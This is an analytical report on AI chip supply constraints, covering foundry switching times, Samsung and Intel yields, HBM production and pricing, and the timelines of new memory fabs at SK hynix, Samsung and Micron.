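A funder has little to gain from paying for faster learning at TSMC's new N3 fabs. These fabs will use a process that has been in production since 2023, so their yields should start close to those of the existing fabs, and the ramp will depend mainly on installing and qualifying tools. TSMC can also afford the engineers and test wafers itself. Samsung and Intel probably have more room to improve, but they lack the production volume that would help them do so.

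### Why customers cannot simply switch

A chip design depends on the process used to make the chip. Each foundry has its own rules for the size and spacing of features, transistor models and library of basic circuits. Designers also buy or build larger blocks, such as the connections to HBM, for a particular process. Moving to another foundry means replacing most of these and checking the whole chip again. Even TSMC's N3B and N3E processes have different design rules, so customers had to adapt their designs to move between them.

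Wei's estimate of about five years for the whole path from choosing a foundry to high-volume output is plausible. In July he said that choosing a foundry is "not buying milk from 7-Eleven". The durations below are rough estimates for a large accelerator:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Make test chips to assess the process | 9 to 12 months |
| Adapt the design | 12 to 18 months |
| Make masks and the first wafers | 5 to 6 months |
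| Test the chip, correct it and make a second version | 6 to 9 months |
| Approve the finished package and ramp up | 12 to 15 months |
| Total | 44 to 60 months |

Some of these steps can overlap, and a customer that has already made test chips can skip the first. More design engineers could shorten the second. The third depends mostly on how long wafers take to make, although making the masks adds time. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* quotes an older industry survey that found it took about a week to make and ship a single 28-nanometre mask. A leading-edge chip needs dozens of masks, and they are more complex.

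A customer that began switching from scratch in December 2026 would reach high-volume output between about August 2030 and December 2031. Wei's rule for construction implies that a new TSMC fab could begin production sooner, so switching mainly helps companies that have already begun, such as Tesla. Chiam and colleagues report that Samsung and TSMC are both to make Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips. This gives Tesla two sources of supply, but it has to pay for much of the design work twice.

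### Samsung and Intel in 2026

Samsung's yields on its 2-nanometre process had reached about 55% by May 2026, according to reports cited in New Kerala's *TSMC Unveils 2nm Roadmap and Advanced Packaging Breakthroughs at Symposium*. If that figure applies to a phone processor of about 1 square centimetre, the simple formula implies 0.6 defects per square centimetre. Fewer than 1% of 8-square-centimetre dies would then be flawless. With the spare circuits assumed earlier, about 30% would be usable, compared with 82% at 0.1 defects per square centimetre, so Samsung would need 2.7 times as many wafers to make the same number of accelerators. Its yields may have improved since May.

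Samsung makes an inference chip for Nvidia and also has a large AI order from Tesla. In July 2025 it announced a $16.5 billion contract running to the end of 2033, which Musk said was for AI6 chips from Samsung's new fab in Texas. That is about $2 billion a year, while TSMC's high-performance computing business brought in nearly $32 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Samsung doesn't publish its 2-nanometre capacity. An analyst on TSMC's July call suggested that Samsung could use its large memory profits to pay for more capacity, but Samsung also has a reason to invest in memory first because it is so profitable.

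Intel has a new fab in Arizona for its leading-edge process, 18A. Tom's Hardware estimates the fab's full capacity at about 40,000 wafers a month, less than half its estimate for TSMC's N2 at the end of 2026. Much of that capacity will go to Intel's own processors. Intel said in 2024 that 18A had fewer than 0.4 defects per square centimetre. At 0.4, about 4% of 8-square-centimetre dies would have no defects. The process has presumably improved since it entered production, but Intel has not given a comparable figure for accelerator-sized dies.

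Intel has few outside customers. Its foundry business had revenue of $17.8 billion in 2025, but other companies accounted for only $307 million of that, or 1.7%, and mainly bought packaging. Chiam and colleagues think the TSMC shortage and the US government's support for Intel could bring it more orders. Mujtaba reports in *TSMC’s CEO Calls Intel a Formidable Competitor* that Wei made the remark in April.

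Samsung and Intel need large orders to improve their yields, but customers want good yields before they place large orders. A funder could share the risk by offering to pay for wafers that either company loses while learning to make a large accelerator. Foundry contracts already share this risk to some extent. Goldberg and colleagues cite one in which TSMC promised a chip designer a yield of at least 65% on its first 300 wafers. If defects at Samsung fell from 0.6 to 0.3 per square centimetre, usable yield in the example above would rise from 30% to 55%, giving over 80% more accelerator dies from the same wafers.

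## Making high-bandwidth memory and switching ordinary memory lines to it

Memory makers can make more HBM without waiting for a new fab, because HBM wafers start on the same lines as ordinary DRAM. But switching a line requires some new equipment, and each extra gigabyte of HBM means making about three fewer gigabytes of ordinary memory.

### From DRAM wafer to finished stack

Most of the work on an HBM wafer is the same as for any other DRAM. The main difference is the vertical copper wiring, called through-silicon vias (TSVs). Etching tools cut thousands of holes into the silicon, each a few thousandths of a millimetre wide and about ten times as deep. Other tools coat the holes with an insulator, fill them with copper and polish the surface flat.

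At this point the wafer is nearly 0.8 millimetres thick, and a stack of twelve layers this thick would be far too tall to sit beside a processor. The maker glues the wafer face down to a stiff carrier, because silicon bends and cracks easily once it is thinned. It then grinds away the back until only about 0.03 to 0.05 millimetres remain and the ends of the copper wires show. Finally, it adds metal contacts to the back, removes the carrier and cuts the wafer into dies.

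Makers test the dies and stack only those that pass. Samsung and Micron put a thin film between the dies and bond each layer with heat and pressure. SK hynix melts the solder for the whole stack at once, then fills the gaps with a liquid resin that hardens and helps carry heat away. The industry plans to move eventually to hybrid bonding, which joins copper to copper without solder and leaves thinner gaps between the dies. *HBM4 battle shifts to cooling as hybrid bonding slips* (Han, 2026) reports that this change has been delayed, so makers can keep using their current type of bonding machine for longer.

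The maker stacks the DRAM dies on the base die. SK hynix buys its HBM4 base dies from TSMC, which makes them on an older process than N3, while Samsung and Micron make their own. Finally, the maker seals the stack and tests it at high temperature and full speed.

### The equipment an ordinary line lacks

| Step | What an ordinary DRAM line is missing |
|---|---|
| DRAM circuits | Nothing |
| TSVs | Deep-etching and copper-filling tools |
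| Thinning | Carrier-bonding machines and grinders for very thin wafers |
| Stacking | Bonding and sealing machines |
| Base die | A logic line, or a supplier that has one |
| Testing | Testers for far more connections, at higher speeds |

Stacking and testing equipment can arrive fairly quickly. *AI 불확실 우려에도 수요 견고”…SK하이닉스, HBM4 생산능력 더 키운다* (권, 2026) reports, citing unnamed equipment suppliers, that SK hynix was discussing orders for HBM4 bonding, cutting and inspection machines in mid-November 2026. The company wanted them in full operation in the first half of 2027, less than eight months later. SK hynix is an established customer with experienced staff, so a newcomer would probably take longer.

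An HBM stack takes roughly six months from wafer start to final test, one and a half to two months longer than ordinary DRAM. If a funder paid in December 2026 for stacking and testing machines alone, the maker could start the DRAM wafers while waiting for the machines, and the extra stacks would appear in about the third quarter of 2027. If the line also lacked TSV tools, which probably have the usual six-to-nine-month wait for etch and deposition equipment, the first extra stacks would more likely appear around the start of 2028.

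Micron's expansion is consistent with a lead time of about a year. *美 마이크론, HBM 생산능력 2배 확대…삼성·SK 격차 줄인다* (권, 2026) reports an industry estimate that Micron made 40,000 to 50,000 HBM wafers a month in 2025 and planned to add as many as 60,000 a month by the end of 2026.

### Why HBM uses so much wafer area

In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues expected the ratio of about three to approach four with HBM4 and to rise further with its successor, HBM4E. Two factors produce it:

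wafer-area ratio = (HBM die area per bit ÷ DRAM die area per bit) × (DRAM yield ÷ HBM yield)

HBM dies are larger because TSVs and the circuits that drive the many connections take up space. HBM4 has twice as many connections as HBM3E, which enlarges the die again (TrendForce, *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%*, 2025). Yield is lower because a stack can fail in thinning, bonding or the final speed test even if every die worked on the wafer.

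Memory makers don't publish the size of each factor. In 2024, TrendForce estimated that an HBM die was 35% to 45% larger than a die of DDR5, the standard memory of servers and PCs, with the same capacity and made on the same process. It put HBM yield, including stacking, 20% to 30% lower. At the middle of each range, HBM needs about 1.9 times as much wafer area per usable bit (1.4 ÷ 0.75), which explains only part of a ratio of three. Larger HBM4 dies and poor early yields would raise the figure. So would comparing HBM made on an older process with DDR5 made on a newer one. SK hynix, for example, makes HBM4 on one generation of DRAM process while moving its ordinary memory to the next.

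A second check uses total output. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2026, HBM will use 22% of DRAM wafers and supply 9% of DRAM bits. Ordinary DRAM accounts for the other 78% of wafers and 91% of bits, so it yields about 2.9 times as many bits per wafer as HBM, or (91 ÷ 78) ÷ (9 ÷ 22).

| End of year | HBM's share of DRAM wafers | HBM's share of DRAM bits | Implied wafer-area ratio |
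|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% | 2.9 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 30% | 13% | 2.9 |

Because of rounding, the 2026 figure could be anywhere from about 2.6 to 3.1. The method may also overstate the ratio while HBM production is growing, because HBM wafers take longer to turn into finished memory. Three is therefore the safer ratio for the industry's 2026 product mix, and four may be right for HBM4 made at low yields. If the yield of a product with a ratio of four rose from 60% to 80%, its ratio would fall to three.

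Larger dies could cancel some of that gain. In October, Samsung said that HBM4E and HBM5 would have bigger dies and many more metal layers than earlier generations (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수*). It expected each gigabyte of HBM to displace more ordinary memory as a result.

### How losses build up in a stack

If each layer has the same chance of success and failures are independent, the yield of a stack is:

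stack yield = (success rate per layer)^(number of layers)

| Success rate per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% | 61% |

A failure near the top of a stack is expensive because the maker usually has to throw away the good dies underneath. Designers include spare TSVs to get around some faults, but spares can't repair a cracked die.

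Speed requirements cause further losses, since a stack can run only as fast as its slowest layer. If 98% of dies still reach Nvidia's target speed after bonding, only 78% of twelve-layer stacks would pass. If Nvidia lowered the target slightly and 99.5% of dies reached it, 94% of stacks would pass, giving Nvidia 20% more usable memory from the same wafers.

Nvidia seems to have relaxed its target of about 11 gigabits per second per connection. In August, TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) gave a range of 8 to 11.7 gigabits per second for Rubin's HBM, though it did not estimate how many stacks were at the slow end. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) also mentions media reports that Nvidia had lowered its bandwidth requirement. At 8 gigabits per second, eight stacks can move about 16 terabytes per second, compared with more than 22 at the original target. More Rubins would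 reach customers, but each would be slower at tasks limited by memory speed, such as generating text.

### Yield and qualification at each maker

Before a memory maker can sell HBM for an accelerator, the accelerator's designer has to test and approve the memory, a step called qualification. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in June 2026 that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had all qualified for HBM4 and were in production, as 钟 (2026) reports in *英伟达黄仁勋：三星、SK 海力士、美光通过认证，有资格供应 HBM4 内存*.

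Approval doesn't guarantee large orders. In July, *Samsung has yet to receive HBM4 volume-production order from Nvidia, Dealsite reports* (Wang, 2026) relayed a Korean report that Nvidia had bought only paid evaluation samples from Samsung. Samsung's HBM4 revenue then more than tripled in the third quarter and reached 60% of its HBM revenue, according to *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (권, 2026). If the July report was right, either Nvidia's orders grew quickly or other customers were buying a great deal.

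| Maker | Reported HBM4 yield | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 80% in August | HBM4 was 60% of HBM revenue in the third quarter |
| SK hynix | Mid-60s to over 70% in November | Volume production began in the third quarter |
| Micron | Not disclosed | Behind on speed in March, qualified by June |

The yields are press estimates. Samsung's comes from *삼성 HBM4 수율 80%···'기술 추격'서 '물량 공세'로* (강, 2026). On 6 November, *SK하이닉스 HBM4 수율 60%대 향상…삼성 추격에 생산 효율 높인다* (조, 2026) put SK hynix's yield in the mid-60s percent. Six days later, *消息称 SK 海力士 HBM4 良率已突破 70%* (杨, 2026) relayed a Korean report of more than 70%. SK hynix has confirmed neither figure. In October it said only that yield had beaten its plan and that it had raised its target (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*).

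Samsung's apparent lead may come from defining yield differently. If its 80% covers only stacking and testing, and 88% of its DRAM dies work before stacking, its overall yield is about 70%, the same as SK hynix's. Different speed requirements at each company could also change the comparison.

Better yield is the cheapest source of extra HBM because it needs no more wafers. Raising yield from 60% to 70% increases output by 16.7%. But makers already have strong reasons to improve yield, so most of the gain from their current efforts belongs in the baseline.

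Memory makers must qualify each new generation of HBM again. HardverFokusz's *NVIDIA-minősítést kapott a Samsung HBM4E memóriája* (2026), citing a Korean newspaper, reports that Samsung's HBM4E passed Nvidia's tests in late September, but Samsung had not confirmed the result. Samsung plans to start volume production in the first half of 2027. A stack that fails qualification for an accelerator adds nothing to the memory supply for that accelerator, so a forecast of HBM4E output for 2027 is less certain than one for HBM4.

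### Using fewer layers

Nvidia can also get more memory stacks from a limited supply of DRAM dies by ordering stacks with fewer dies in each. *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight* (Wang, 2026) reports that by August the company had asked Samsung and SK hynix for more eight-layer HBM4. Shorter stacks are also easier to cool. The two suppliers aim to begin volume shipments of eight-layer HBM4 to Nvidia in the second quarter of 2027, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* (Wang, 2026).

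With 1,200 DRAM dies, a maker can build 100 stacks of twelve layers or 150 of eight. At 99% success per layer, about 89 of the twelve-layer stacks or 138 of the eight-layer stacks would work. Choosing eight layers would give the maker 56% more working stacks, each with a third less memory.

TrendForce said Nvidia was considering four kinds of stack for Rubin Ultra, the next version of Rubin. The capacities below assume eight stacks per GPU, which is consistent with TrendForce's June forecast of 384 gigabytes for the original design.

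| Kind of stack | Memory per stack | Memory per GPU | DRAM dies per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer HBM4E | 48 GB | 384 GB | 96 |
| 8-layer HBM4E | 32 GB | 256 GB | 64 |
| 12-layer HBM4 | 36 GB | 288 GB | 96 |
| 8-layer HBM4 | 24 GB | 192 GB | 64 |

All four are far below the fourfold increase over Rubin that Chiam and colleagues expected in March, although their figure may count a larger package as one GPU. Forecasts of how many accelerators a given HBM supply can support therefore depend heavily on a design decision that Nvidia had not made by August.

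Shorter stacks shift some of the pressure to base dies and stacking. SK hynix told analysts that it takes more of both to supply the same capacity with fewer layers, which may be one reason it wants more bonding machines. Eight-layer HBM also costs 10% to 20% more per gigabyte because each base die serves less memory, according to TrendForce estimates in 박 (2026), *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*.

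### Why memory makers lost their reason to switch

HBM used to earn more per wafer than ordinary DRAM. It lost that advantage partly because HBM prices are mostly fixed for a year, while ordinary DRAM prices change every quarter. DRAM prices surged after Nvidia began negotiating its 2026 HBM supply. Those talks started in May 2025, when buyers still had more bargaining power than sellers, according to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025).

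By the first quarter of 2026, TrendForce estimated that a wafer of server DDR5 brought in more revenue and profit than a wafer of HBM. Higher DRAM prices therefore reduced the cost of SK hynix's shift from HBM4 to ordinary DRAM, which *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push* (Chiang, 2026) also described.

Not everyone agreed that HBM was less profitable. In July, *메모리 반도체 3사, 'HBM4 수율' 경쟁 점화…하반기 수익 판가름* (권, 2026) still called it a high-margin product and said that makers were turning back to it as DRAM price rises slowed. Profit depends on yield, so HBM could have been more profitable than ordinary DRAM for some companies but not others.

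To be indifferent between the two, a memory maker needs an HBM price of at least:

break-even HBM price = wafer-area ratio × ordinary DRAM price + extra processing cost

At a ratio of three, HBM must sell for at least $3 per gigabit when ordinary DRAM sells for $1. In January, S&P Global (2026) reported forecasts that the three makers' ordinary DRAM would average between $0.70 and $1.06 per gigabit in 2026. Prices then rose much faster than forecast.

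### How the 2027 contracts settled the choice

Buyers agreed to pay much more for HBM. 박 (2026) reports in *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영* that SK hynix said on 28 October that it had settled 2027 prices and volumes with its main HBM customers and that the profit gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM would narrow significantly. A day later, Samsung said it had sold all its 2027 HBM at its target prices and customers were still asking for more.

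Neither company published its prices. After talking to people at an industry conference in August, the investment bank Cantor estimated that SK hynix's HBM4 cost Nvidia $32 per gigabyte, Broadcom $36 and AMD $40 (박, 2026, *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*). At $32, the HBM in one Rubin costs about $9,200. TrendForce forecast in September that the average price of all HBM would rise 121% in 2027, partly because the more expensive HBM4 would make up more of the total.

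Even at these prices, HBM probably earns less per wafer than ordinary DRAM. Nvidia's $32 per gigabyte is $4 per gigabit. If a wafer yields a third as many gigabits of HBM as of ordinary DRAM, HBM at that price matches ordinary DRAM at $1.33 per gigabit, before counting HBM's extra processing cost. SK hynix's ordinary DRAM averaged about $0.40 per gigabit in 2025. If its price has risen in line with the whole market, it was roughly $1.60 to $1.80 by the third quarter of 2026. This estimate is crude, but it agrees with SK hynix's statement that the gap would narrow, which implies that it would not close.

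A buyer who wanted a maker to switch more lines would have to cover the rest of the gap, as TrendForce also noted in August. With ordinary DRAM at $1.60 and a ratio of three, the break-even price is about $38 per gigabyte, or $1,800 more per Rubin than Nvidia pays. With DRAM at $1.80 and a ratio of four, the extra cost per Rubin is about $7,400. A buyer could afford either sum for an accelerator that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. The harder problem is that SK hynix had in effect sold both its DRAM and its HBM through 2029, so it would have to take the wafers from customers who were expecting them.

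TrendForce expects HBM shipments in bits to grow by 50% to 60% in 2027. That is 0.4 to 0.5 times its forecast price rise, which gives a rough estimate of HBM's supply elasticity. Some of the growth would have happened at the old prices, and much of it comes from wafers that would otherwise have made ordinary DRAM. The supply elasticity of all DRAM, including HBM, is much lower.

### What a shift of ten percentage points would do

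If memory makers moved 10% of all DRAM wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, HBM's share of wafers would rise from 22%, TrendForce's figure for the end of 2026, to 32%. The table keeps total wafer output fixed and shows memory as a percentage of all DRAM bits before the shift.

| Wafer-area ratio | HBM gained | Ordinary DRAM lost | Total DRAM lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.9 points (43% more HBM) | 11.7 points (13% less) | 7.8 points |
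| 4 | 2.9 points (32% more HBM) | 11.7 points (13% less) | 8.8 points |

Chiam and colleagues' figures imply total DRAM demand of about 49 billion gigabytes in 2026. On that basis, a year of the extra HBM would be enough for 5 million to 7 million Rubins, but TSMC could not make nearly that many logic dies. By diverting a quarter of smartphone makers' N3 wafers, it could make 0.7 million extra Rubins, which would need only 1 to 1.4 percentage points of DRAM wafers.

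A full ten-point shift would also require about 45% more capacity for TSVs, stacking and testing. TrendForce already expects HBM's share of DRAM wafers to rise by eight points during 2027, so a funder's extra ten points would take it to 40% by the end of the year.

Weaker sales of phones and PCs could free some wafers without a bidding war. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25% fall in consumer device shipments would release DRAM equal to nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand, measured in bits. Each gigabit of ordinary memory given up yields only a third or a quarter of a gigabit of HBM, so the freed wafers would meet 20% to 27% of HBM demand. Chiam and colleagues expected shipments to fall by only 10% to 15%, and thought that memory makers had already planned for it.

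A large shift would hurt phone and PC buyers most. The same analysis implies that consumer devices use about 28% of all DRAM. If servers kept their full supply, a ten-point shift would cut the memory available for consumer devices by about 42%, compared with 4% to 6% for the smaller shift that matches TSMC's extra logic. People in the industry told Cantor that phone and PC makers were already putting less memory in their products because they could not get enough.

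Switching more lines to HBM would make ordinary DRAM scarcer for AI buyers too, since their servers also use it. TrendForce reports that Nvidia has halved the conventional memory on its next Vera Rubin modules because it expects that type of DRAM to stay scarce through 2027.

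## Building new memory fabs

Switching production lines to HBM leaves less memory for other buyers, so makers need new fabs to raise total memory output. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron were all building them in 2026.

### The plants and their dates

Most of the dates below come from the companies. An asterisk marks a date that comes only from press reports, which often cite unnamed suppliers or builders.

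| Plant | Approved or announced | Construction began or begins | First cleanroom opens | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix M15X, Cheongju | April 2024 | April 2024 (restart) | October 2025 | First wafers planned for February 2026 |
| SK hynix Yongin fab 1 | July 2024 | February 2025 | February 2027 | Fourth quarter of 2027* |
| SK hynix Yongin fab 2 | August 2026 | July 2027 | June 2029 | No date given |
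| SK hynix M17, Cheongju (NAND flash) | August 2026 | February 2027 | December 2028 | First half of 2029 |
| Samsung P4, Pyeongtaek | Before 2024 | Before 2024 | Already open in part | Full operation by end of 2026* |
| Samsung P5, first fab | November 2025 (restart) | 2023, then halted* | Fitting-out from late 2026* | 2028 |
| Samsung P5, second fab | No date given | Second half of 2026* | No date given | No date given |
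| Micron Idaho, first fab | 2022 | 2023 | No date given | Mid-2027 |
| Micron Idaho, second fab | 2025 | No date given | No date given | After 2028 |
| Micron New York | 2022 | January 2026 | No date given | 2030 |

M17 will make NAND flash, the storage memory in solid-state drives, and will add no HBM. NAND is far too slow to replace DRAM. News reports often add M17's cost to that of the second Yongin fab because SK hynix's board approved both on the same day, for a total of 54.3 trillion won ($38 billion). Only 35.2 trillion won of that is for DRAM.

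M15X is the only new SK hynix fab that could add HBM in 2026. The company originally planned to build it between October 2022 and early 2025, according to a release that TechPowerUp reposted, but the project stalled when memory prices fell. SK hynix revived it in April 2024 and aimed to finish in November 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025), citing the October earnings call, reports that the company moved in the first equipment about a month early.

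The gain in production at M15X is harder to measure because the original date could refer to either wafers entering the fab or finished memory. In June 2024, The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Invests 103 Trillion Won Over 5 Years* gave the third quarter of 2026 as the start of mass production. An SK hynix executive later said that the first wafers would enter the fab in February 2026, according to Reuters' *SK Hynix speeds up new chip fab opening to meet memory demand* (2026). That is a gain of at least five months if the original date referred to wafers entering the fab. If it referred to finished memory, M15X was only on schedule, because HBM takes about six months to produce and wafers started in February would become finished stacks in August.

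Samsung's P4 fab is the other source of extra HBM in the near term. DIGITIMES's *Samsung fast-tracks Pyeongtaek fabs to turn HBM4 edge into AI memory scale* reports that Samsung wants all of it running by the end of 2026. TrendForce reports that Samsung is building a line there for its latest HBM.

P5 is less certain. Samsung began work on it in 2023 but stopped when the memory market weakened, according to SemiMedia's *Samsung to resume P5 fab project in Pyeongtaek as memory cycle stabilises* (2026). It announced the restart in November 2025, with operation from 2028 (SemiMedia (2025)). Reports of its progress conflict. In August 2026, TrendForce's *Memory Giants Race Ahead* (2026) relayed a Korean report that the outer structure was finished and the project was six months ahead of schedule. Another report relayed by TrendForce that month said Samsung was still laying foundations for both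 P5 fabs. It also said new fabs usually take more than three years from construction to shipments. That fits the date in Borecraft's *Samsung expands DRAM production capacity*, a blog post based on a Korean newspaper, which puts mass production in late 2028, three years after the restart.

Micron's schedule moved earlier in Idaho and later in New York. In September 2025, Micron expected its first Idaho fab to produce wafers in the second half of 2027. By December it was aiming for mid-2027, according to MarketBeat (2025), a gain of six months at most. For New York, 박 (2026), in *4년 기다린 마이크론 뉴욕 메가팹…2029년부터 D램 생산*, gave 2029 as the start of DRAM production, but *Albany just ran its first wafers on a new chipmaking tool* (2026) reported in December that Micron expects the first wafers in 2030, which is the safer date to use.

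In Asia, Micron is expanding in places where it already operates. Borecraft's *Samsung’s P4 HBM pivot tightens the 2027 DRAM crunch* (2026) dates Micron's new line in Singapore to 2027. Micron has described the HBM plant there as a packaging site, so it will stack DRAM that other fabs make. Nikkei reported in late 2025 that Micron also planned an HBM fab in Hiroshima, with shipments from about 2028. The quickest addition may be a finished fab in Tongluo, Taiwan, which Micron agreed in principle to buy from the chipmaker Powerchip for $1.8 billion in January 2026. Micron expected significant DRAM output there from the second half of 2027. Buying an existing cleanroom therefore adds memory output in about a year and a half to two years, but few owners have one to sell.

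### How much time a prepared site saves

SK hynix has published enough dates to compare four projects:

| Plant | Site | Approval to first cleanroom | Construction to first cleanroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| M15X | Existing campus, work already begun | 18 months | 18 months |
| M17 | Existing campus | 28 months | 22 months |
| Yongin fab 1 | New cluster | 31 months | 24 months |
| Yongin fab 2 | Same cluster | 34 months | 23 months |

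The 18-month figure for M15X understates how long it took to build. SK hynix told analysts that the fab had taken two years, which probably includes about six months of work before the pause. If M15X is counted as two years, all four projects take 22 to 24 months from the start of construction to the first cleanroom, whether the site is old or new. M15X is also much smaller than the others. The Asia Business Daily's *Yongin Cluster Investment to Expand to 600 Trillion Won* puts the first Yongin fab at six times the size of M15X.

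A prepared site saves time mainly before construction. M17 and the second Yongin fab make the fairest comparison because the board approved them together. M17 should open six months sooner, mostly because its construction starts five months earlier. SK hynix chose Cheongju partly because its fabs there already have power and water, according to TechRepublic's *SK hynix Approves $38 Billion Memory Expansion as AI Demand Strains Supply* (2026). But existing utilities can't fully explain the earlier start, because Song (2026) reports that the first stage of power and water supply for the second Yongin fab was 99% complete in August. SK hynix may not want to start that fab while crews are still busy with the first.

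Building a fab in a new region takes far longer than building one beside an existing site. Micron announced its Idaho and New York fabs within weeks of each other in 2022. The Idaho fab, which is next to the company's headquarters and research fab, should produce wafers less than five years after the announcement. The New York fab will take about eight years. Micron was still working through an environmental study there in September 2025, broke ground in January 2026, and poured the first concrete that July.

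The memory fabs planned for southwestern Korea look similar. *SK hynix May Add Just One-Sixth Of Its Planned New Memory Capacity* (Saleem, 2026) cites an estimate of five years for the foundations and another three or four for cleanrooms and equipment. Five years is long for foundations alone, so the estimate presumably includes preparing the land and utilities. SK hynix's chairman, Chey Tae-won, said the company's existing cluster south of Seoul took nine years to establish, according to PBS's *South Korean tech giants will invest $518 billion in chip plants*. Money committed to a new region in December 2026 would therefore buy little memory before about 2034.

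### Three months at one fab, twelve years off the plan

SK hynix's first Yongin fab shows how much time a rich, motivated company can save. The company approved the fab in July 2024 and planned to open the first cleanroom in May 2027. The city issued its permit early, so construction began on 24 February 2025 rather than in March as planned, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Breaks Ground on Phase 1 Fab at Yongin Cluster*. A year later, with DRAM prices soaring, SK hynix moved the opening to February 2027. That cut three months, or about 9%, from the planned 34 months between approval and opening. The new date had not changed by mid-November 2026, when the first phase was 85.6% complete (이, 2026, *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다*).

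In June 2026, SK hynix said it would finish all four fabs in its Yongin cluster by 2033 instead of 2045. It plans to do this mainly by shortening the wait between projects, not by building each fab faster. The three later fabs are now due to follow the first at a rate of one every two years instead of one every six. Each still needs about two years of construction before its first cleanroom opens. The original plan had longer gaps because SK hynix did not expect to need the fabs sooner.

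The twelve years therefore add no supply until the second fab opens in mid-2029, and most of the benefit comes in the 2030s. The three months at the first fab matter more to memory buyers in 2027 and 2028.

The later cleanrooms of a fab already under construction fall between these two cases. The first Yongin fab will have six cleanrooms in two buildings, with the second building due in June 2028. In January, *SK Hynix to open cleanroom at Yongin fab two months early* (Hornbeck, 2026) reported that the company had moved the second cleanroom from 2028 to 2027 and the third from 2029 to 2028. This large gain of a year was possible because the shell would be there anyway.

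Samsung is saving time in the same way. It had planned to build the two P5 fabs one after the other, but at the government's request it is now building them in parallel. Borecraft reports that the second will be an exact copy of the first so that customers do not have to qualify its memory again. If customers agree to skip that step, it could save months at the end of the project, when extra builders no longer help.

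In June, Chey said that there was no way to move much faster (SemiMedia). Only three months earlier, he had said that SK hynix planned no new fab (Tom's Hardware, *SK hynix to double memory wafer capacity over five years*). Deciding earlier would have saved more time than any later effort to speed up. Similarly, M15X would have been finished in early 2025, well before the shortage became severe, if SK hynix had kept to its first schedule.

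### Opening a cleanroom and filling it

Equipping a memory fab costs far more than building it. SK hynix will spend about 31 trillion won ($21.5 billion) on the buildings and cleanrooms of its first Yongin fab, excluding equipment. At its M15X fab, the building cost about 5.3 trillion won out of a planned total of more than 20 trillion, which leaves at least 14.7 trillion for tools. The first Yongin fab is six times the size, so if spending on tools scales with size, its tools would cost about 88 trillion won. That would bring the fab's total cost to about 120 trillion won, roughly three-quarters of it for tools. This estimate is probably low, because SK hynix plans to spend 600 trillion won on four fabs, an average of 150 trillion each.

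SK hynix is equipping its Yongin Y1 fab in small steps. According to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Starts Yongin Y1 Equipment Orders* (2026), the first orders cover only about 20,000 wafers a month. TrendForce puts the fab's eventual capacity at 360,000 wafers a month, which SK hynix hopes to reach in the first half of 2030. If the fab's six cleanrooms are equal in size, each has room for 60,000, and the first orders will fill a third of one.

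Installation should start in March or April 2027, and the first production wafers should leave the fab in the fourth quarter, eight to ten months after the cleanroom opens. After stacking and testing, the first extra HBM would probably reach customers in early 2028. SK hynix also needs packaging plants to stack the new chips. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Breaks Ground on First U.S. Advanced Packaging Plant* (2026) reports that a large one in Cheongju should be complete by the end of 2027, just in time for the first wafers. The Korea Times' *SK hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026) gives a 2029 date for a smaller plant in Indiana, which seems to have been delayed from the second half of 2028.

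SK hynix prepares buildings ahead of demand but adjusts tool installation to demand as it appears, chief financial officer Kim Woo-hyun said on the company's October 2026 earnings call. Samsung calls its version of this approach "Shell First". *Samsung speeds up construction of P5 cleanroom for HBM production* (Hornbeck, 2026) reports that Samsung has moved cleanroom work at its P5 fab from early 2027 to late 2026. A chipmaker that builds only the shell early risks about a quarter of the total investment if prices fall.

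This caution helps explain a July 2026 report that SK hynix might add only one-sixth of its planned new capacity by 2028. The origin of the figure is unclear. Deep News' *SK hynix's 2028 Capacity Additions May Be Only One-Sixth of Original Plan* credits Bank of America. Saleem also credits the bank in his opening paragraph, but later attributes the figure to an unnamed insider in Taiwan's memory industry. Neither gives the number of wafers in the original plan.

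The figure is plausible if it refers to SK hynix's plan for 2030. The company reportedly wants to increase its DRAM output from about 550,000 wafers a month to 1 million, and one-sixth of that increase is 75,000. M15X, with a sixth of the first Yongin fab's capacity, would add about 60,000 wafers a month, and the first Yongin tools would add another 20,000, for a total of 80,000. On this reading, the report compares what SK hynix will have in 2028 with what it wants in 2030, so the shortfall is mostly due to timing. SK hynix can still order more tools for 2028.

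Growth is also slow because makers are closing old plants and upgrading others, which reduces the number of wafers they can start, according to Deep News. Bank of America reportedly expects Korea's operating memory capacity to grow by less than 10% a year as a result. The effect on memory output is smaller than wafer counts suggest, because a wafer made on a newer process holds more memory.

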